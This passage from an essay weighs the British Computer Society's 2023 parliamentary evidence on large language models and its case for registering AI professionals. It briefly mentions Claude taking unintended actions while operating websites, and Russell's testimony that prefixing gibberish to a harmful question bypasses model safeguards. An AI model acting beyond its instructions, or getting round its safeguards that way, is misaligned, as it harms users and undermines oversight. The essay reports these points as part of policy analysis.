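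BCS's prediction that smaller models would run on personal devices came true quickly. Google put its Gemini Nano model on a phone in December 2023, and in October 2024 Apple began releasing features that use an on-device model with about three billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers). But BCS described this as the main direction of development, while the Royal Statistical Society expected models to grow. Larger and smaller models have instead developed side by side, as the Lords committee expected.

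BCS also predicted an era of specialised models instead of reliance on a single generalist. Specialised products do exist, such as a system that prescribes acne treatments from a short list (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). But general
 models now do expert work too. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review.

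BCS was right that models would handle images and sound and work with other tools. OpenAI released GPT-4o, which works with text, images and audio, in May 2024. By 2026, models could operate websites, which is how Claude took its unintended actions.

BCS said that high training costs might limit the adoption of LLMs, which was half right. Costs restricted who could build the most advanced models. For example, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026). But costs did not stop people from using LLMs. In a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had asked AI for advice (404 Media, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, November 2026).

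The environmental warning was sound. Asianet Newsable (November 2026) reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* that the International Energy Agency expects data centres' electricity use to double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase.

On employment, BCS thought that LLMs could change jobs rather than eliminate them, but called the outcome uncertain, and it remains so. Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend implied. The researchers named AI as a possible cause and attributed the gap to a lack of hiring rather than to layoffs. BCS had not considered that employers might keep their staff but stop recruiting.

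### Were LLMs a distraction from reasoning?

BCS's worst misjudgement was about reasoning. Nyamande called LLMs "a distraction in relation to increasing the reasoning power of AI systems". BCS thought they seemed to reason well only because people read human qualities into them. Nyamande also said they would struggle with "non-trivial arithmetic".

The remark about arithmetic was fair in 2023. An LLM writes text in small pieces and does a limited amount of computation for each one. If it has to answer 47 × 68 immediately, it must do the whole calculation before it writes the first digit. If it first writes that 47 × 60 is 2,820 and 47 × 8 is 376, it only has to add them to get 3,196. Researchers already knew that writing out steps helped. The source Nyamande cited for the weakness was a Google Research post from August 2023 about teaching language models to reason.

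Developers then trained models to work this way. A model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. Training rewards attempts that reach the right answer, which makes the model more likely to reason the same way again. Over many rounds, the model learns to break problems down, check its work and abandon approaches that fail.

OpenAI released an early version of its first such model, o1, in September 2024, a year after BCS wrote to the Lords. OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a demanding American mathematics exam for school students, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

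By 2026, models were solving problems that had defeated professional mathematicians. In 1946, Paul Erdős conjectured that, among points on a flat surface, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026) that an internal OpenAI model had disproved this that month and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

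BCS was right that a fluent answer can create an illusion of reasoning. But other people or software can check a proof, so judging it does not depend on impressions. Performance is still uneven outside mathematics. OpenAI (November 2026) estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those involving writing code to serve models to users.

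This misjudgement also affected BCS's policy advice. If further work on LLMs would not lead to reasoning, the government had little need to prepare for much more capable ones and could sensibly wait before writing rules for them.

### Does ChatGPT refuse requests because of hand-written rules?

BCS believed that ChatGPT combined an LLM with symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge that people can read. Smith and De Silva stated this as fact and compared the technique to the "expert systems" of the 1980s. Nyamande wrote more cautiously that developers were "likely" to have added such rules to prevent racist or sexist answers. Neither document cites a source for the claim.

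When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it described a different method, based on *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang and colleagues. People first write good answers for the model to imitate. They then rank several of the model's answers to the same question, and a second model learns to predict their rankings. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Refusing a harmful request is therefore mostly learned behaviour, and unusual wording can prevent it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Lords committee that users could bypass a model's safeguards by putting unintelligible text before a harmful question.

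Written rules do play a part in training. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI gave a language model a rubric written by people and used the model to judge whether GPT-4 had refused appropriately. But the model interpreted the rubric, and GPT-4 learned from the resulting scores, whereas an expert system applies fixed logical rules to each case.

BCS's warning that such measures could hide a model's faults was better supported, because training a chatbot to avoid offensive answers does not necessarily remove the biases it learned from its data.

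## What part did BCS give to professional accountability?

BCS said little about professional accountability in its evidence to Parliament, though it said a great deal about it elsewhere. Neither submission asked for a law requiring AI developers to register, although BCS's chief executive had called for licences a few months before the Lords evidence. Registration gives developers useful duties, but anyone BCS removes from its register can still work in AI.

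### What the submissions asked for

In the Commons evidence, BCS wanted to hold organisations to relevant standards. It did not mention its own code of conduct or propose registering the people who build or run AI systems, though it could have cited public support for the idea. Business Biscuit, a business news site, reported that 62% of people in an autumn 2020 YouGov poll for BCS said programmers should be chartered professionals, meeting the same standards as chartered accountants. BCS instead gave MPs a different figure from 2020.

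In the Lords evidence, which went slightly further, Nyamande wrote that registration, professional standards and responsible computing "form the basis" of how BCS approaches AI safety. He linked this to BCS's membership of the Alliance for Data Science Professionals, which sets shared standards for certifying data scientists. He listed the other members as the Royal Statistical Society, the National Physical Laboratory, the Alan Turing Institute, the Operational Research Society, and the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications. He did not say who should have to register or whether the law should require it, so peers had no specific proposal on registration to recommend.

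BCS had been much bolder in public. When the Competition and Markets Authority began a review of the AI market in May 2023, Rashik Parmar, then BCS's chief executive, responded by calling for licences. BCS (2023) quoted him saying that he would not want a surgeon without the right code of ethics to operate on him, yet IT professionals could build and deploy complex technologies without the same professionalism. Digital Watch's *Trust in the age of AI* reports that he suggested a register for computer scientists whose AI work involved critical infrastructure or could endanger life.

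The two messages are easy to confuse. BCS's web page *Artificial intelligence (AI)* lists the Commons evidence two lines above a Telegraph headline about computer scientists needing licences to develop AI. BCS has not explained why it left licensing out of the Lords evidence. It may have done so because a compulsory licence is hard to reconcile with light-touch regulation.

### What the surveys support

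BCS's evidence for a problem with professional standards came mainly from two surveys, both older than ChatGPT. In 2018, over 4,400 BCS members rated the general standard of ethical practice in the organisations where they worked. Of these, 24% called it quite or very low, 32% quite or very high and 36% neither, while 8% did not know.

BCS concluded that standards of AI governance were not uniformly high across the UK. The survey was about IT in general, so BCS had to assume that organisations governed AI much as they governed their other technology. That is plausible, but many of these organisations may not have used AI at all in 2018. BCS also did not say how many members it asked. The figures do support the more modest conclusion that IT professionals saw a lot of variation in ethical practice.

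In the second survey, in 2020, YouGov asked 2,076 adults which organisations they trusted to use algorithms to make decisions about them personally. Of these, 53% trusted none and 16% did not know. Health and social care was the most trusted, at only 17%. This is good evidence of public distrust, but not of how well the systems were governed. The question also did not cover whether people would rather have a human decide. A public row that year over an algorithm that estimated exam results may have affected the answers.

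Neither survey tested whether registration would help. BCS's *AI brings new ethical challenges and the need for professional registration* reports a third, more relevant survey, which BCS ran in August 2023, the month before the Lords evidence. Of the 1,304 members who replied, 19% said they had faced an ethical challenge at work in the past year. BCS raised this to "about a third" by counting everyone who had not answered "no", including the 12% who were unsure.

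BCS asked members who had raised an ethical issue how their employers had supported them, and 41% of those who answered said they had received no support. Of that group, 13% said they had been threatened with dismissal or disciplinary action, or had left their jobs. One member said their employer "reprimanded me for raising the issue and threatened my job". BCS used the survey to argue that everyone in a high-stakes IT role, particularly in AI, should be a registered professional. But these respondents already belonged to a professional body with a code of conduct, and some of them still lacked an employer who would listen. BCS also recommended better protection for whistleblowers.

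### How registration works

BCS awards the title of Chartered IT Professional (CITP), which it says validates a person's technical expertise and professional behaviour. It can also award Chartered Engineer status under licence from the Engineering Council. All BCS members, chartered or not, must keep their skills up to date and follow the BCS code of conduct.

The code covers the public interest, competence and integrity, duties to an employer or client, and duties to the profession. BCS last reviewed it in June 2022 (BCS, 2022). Suppose a BCS member works on the council's system for flagging suspicious benefit claims, the invented example used earlier.

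| Duty under the code | What she might have to do |
| --- | --- |
| Work only within her competence | Turn down the job of testing for bias if she has never learned how |
| Have due regard for the public's wellbeing and other people's rights | Consider what happens to claimants whose payments stop |
| Not misrepresent or withhold information about a system's performance | Disclose its error rate, unless a lawful duty of confidentiality prevents her |
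| Point out the risks when instructions conflict with her judgement | Warn her manager that the system is not ready |
| Report other members' breaches | Tell BCS if a fellow member fakes the test results |

Anyone can report a breach, and BCS considers each report under its disciplinary procedures. The most severe penalty is expulsion.

These duties could lead a manager who hears a clear warning to delay the launch, and a developer can cite the code when she refuses to hide an error rate. But the code applies to "the conduct of the individual", not to the business or ethics of her employer. The council can still launch the system after she has explained the risks, and if she resigns, it can replace her with someone who has never registered.

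The code applies to members wherever they work, but not to the many developers abroad who are not members. If the council's system relied on an American company's LLM, BCS could do nothing about how that company had trained the model.

Alastair Revell, then BCS's president, acknowledged the main weakness during the 2024 election campaign. Business Biscuit's *Strike off unethical tech bosses, professional body urges next government* quotes him saying that BCS could remove members but "can't stop people from practising, because we don't regulate them". He wanted the next government to make chartered status a regularly renewed licence to practise in key areas such as AI.

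### The Horizon case

BCS often cited the Post Office scandal as a reason for registration. The Post Office prosecuted branch managers over shortfalls shown by its faulty Horizon accounting software, and many innocent people were convicted. FutureScot reported in early 2024 that BCS thought licensing would make a similar scandal involving AI less likely.

However, registered professionals were already involved in Horizon. A Fujitsu engineer who had worked on it listed his BCS membership and his status as a Chartered Engineer and Chartered IT Professional in a witness statement published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024). The BBC's *What we learned from IT expert at Post Office inquiry* describes him as an expert witness who defended the software in court cases. His case shows that a professional title can lend weight to evidence that the awarding body has not checked, though it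 does not show that he broke the code of conduct.

BCS said it would consider disciplinary action after the public inquiry and any other legal proceedings had ended. Waiting is fairer to the people involved, but it means the code offers no quick remedy. ITPro's *'Unethical' tech leaders should be struck off like negligent doctors* reported that BCS had pledged to revoke the chartered status of any member found in breach.

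*How we risk learning the wrong lessons from the Horizon IT scandal* (HackerNoon, 2024) objected that the Horizon prosecutions went ahead even though the lawyers involved belonged to a heavily regulated profession. It said that some regulation of software engineers might help, but that organisations needed a culture in which staff could safely raise problems, and whistleblowers needed stronger legal protection. BCS's 2023 survey is consistent with this view.

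### Do codes of ethics change decisions?

The best available test casts doubt on whether simply giving developers a code of ethics changes their decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) studied the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a US-based international computing society. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience.

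Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as a lead developer. The researchers randomly split them into two groups. They told one group (34 students and 56 professionals) only that the company had strong ethical standards. They told the other (29 students and 49 professionals) that the ACM code was central to the company's culture, showed them a short version, and let them open the full text. Everyone considered 11 dilemmas, mostly based on questions that developers had posted online. For each one, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

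Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to how either students or professionals answered any of the dilemmas. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software to cheat emissions tests. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code (43%) were willing to write test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not (38%).

Knowing about the Volkswagen case may have mattered more. None of the 19 students who mentioned it afterwards had agreed to write the software, whereas 12 of the other 44 had. The researchers suggested that developers might make better decisions if they saw how their choices resembled well-known scandals. But they had not randomly assigned this knowledge, and students who follow such news may differ in other ways.

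The experiment has important limits. With about 50 professionals in each group, it could reliably detect only large effects, of perhaps 25 percentage points or more on a dilemma that divided opinion. The control group had also heard that ethics mattered to the company, so the comparison was between a code and a general appeal to ethics. And participants only said what they would do, and might act differently under pressure from a real manager. Studies in other fields have had mixed results, and several found fewer unethical choices when people had a code.

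BCS can reasonably reply that registration involves more than reading a code. A registered developer has passed an assessment and can lose her status, while McNamara and colleagues' participants had nothing to lose. The strength of this reply depends on how much the status is worth, since losing it matters little if employers don't ask for it.

In *Licensing AI Engineers*, the security expert Schneier (2024) quoted a law journal article proposing that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products. The proposal aims to influence design decisions before they cause harm, and to give companies somewhat less control over them. If the council could employ only licensed developers, for example, it could not easily replace one who refused to launch an unsafe system, so her objection would carry more weight. But Parliament would have to decide which work needed a licence. A rule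 that covered only people who write AI software might not apply to the council officer who buys a finished product and sets the threshold for stopping someone's payment.

### BCS's interest and the engineers' alternative

BCS has an interest in the credentials it recommends, partly because it charges membership fees. That is a reason to compare its recommendations with those of similar bodies, though it does not make its argument wrong.

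The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), which had over 155,000 members, also sent evidence to the Commons inquiry. According to IET guidance, its members accept rules of conduct and a disciplinary procedure, yet the IET did not ask for AI developers to be registered. It wanted legislation to settle who is responsible for an AI system's safety and to create powers to punish misuse. It also wanted an oversight body, possibly within the Health and Safety Executive, to coordinate guidance and impose sanctions.

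The IET reasoned that when an AI system acts independently and causes harm, the person overseeing it may not have been negligent. This exposes a gap in BCS's approach, because a disciplinary panel would have nobody to punish and the victim would still need someone to compensate her. A law could fill this gap by making the developer or the organisation using the system responsible. Registration could still help to prevent the harm, so the two approaches are compatible, but the IET's deals more directly with who is responsible for it.

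### From licences to an assurance profession

BCS continued to raise registration after the election, though not in every document. *BCS' Response* (Penketh, 2025) commented on a government self-assessment tool for organisations that use AI. BCS's experts suggested asking about decision-makers' training and experience, but not about whether they were registered.

In September 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. In third-party assurance, someone independent of the developer checks whether an AI system is safe and trustworthy. The department planned to bring organisations together to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for the people who do this work. These could lead to professional certification or registration. The department also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

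The government was planning a profession for people who check AI, while BCS mainly wanted to register those who build and run it. An advantage of checking is that assessors can test a product regardless of who built it or where they live. But assessors need access to the system, and under a voluntary scheme a developer can refuse it.

BCS published its own proposals the same month in *Trustworthy Technology* (Twelves, Penketh and Howl, 2025), which recommended making registration a condition of all public sector technology jobs, including those done by contractors, starting with senior staff. The government could do much of this as an employer and customer, without licensing the whole industry. In the invented example, the rule would cover the council's own developers and its suppliers' staff, though probably not the people who trained an underlying American model.

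The report drew on a YouGov poll of 2,202 adults in August 2025, in which 85% agreed that IT professionals working on systems that affect the public should have to join a register and follow an independent code, "like doctors or lawyers". In the same poll, 82% wanted registered or chartered status for people in high-impact AI roles, and 75% said they would trust a registered professional more. BCS called the support "irrefutable".

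The poll shows that the idea is popular, but the comparison with doctors and lawyers probably made it more attractive. The published findings do not mention any question about costs. A poll also cannot show that registration makes systems safer. The 2020 survey found distrust of organisations, and a trustworthy developer may not reassure someone who distrusts the police or a bank.

BCS later described the registered individual as a "unit of regulation" in *Priorities of the Business and Trade Committee for 2026*. It argued that professional bodies could make some industry-wide rules unnecessary and update their codes faster than governments could change the law. It also said it was building a register for people working on high-impact AI. As evidence that such oversight works, it cited the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which took 78 cases to a disciplinary tribunal in 2023/24 and closed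 59 law firms. But unlike BCS, which can't close a software company, this regulator has power over firms as well as individuals, and solicitors need its permission to practise.

In its April *Submission to the Business and Trade Committee Call for Evidence* (2026), BCS finally made the case for registration plainly to a parliamentary committee. It said that people who design, deploy or manage AI systems should face the same expectations of registration and accountability as those in medicine, law and engineering. It asked the government to support registration and the growth of an assurance profession, but again did not specify a legal requirement. O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*, reported that BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, was still making the case at a Scottish technology conference that September, three years after the Lords evidence.
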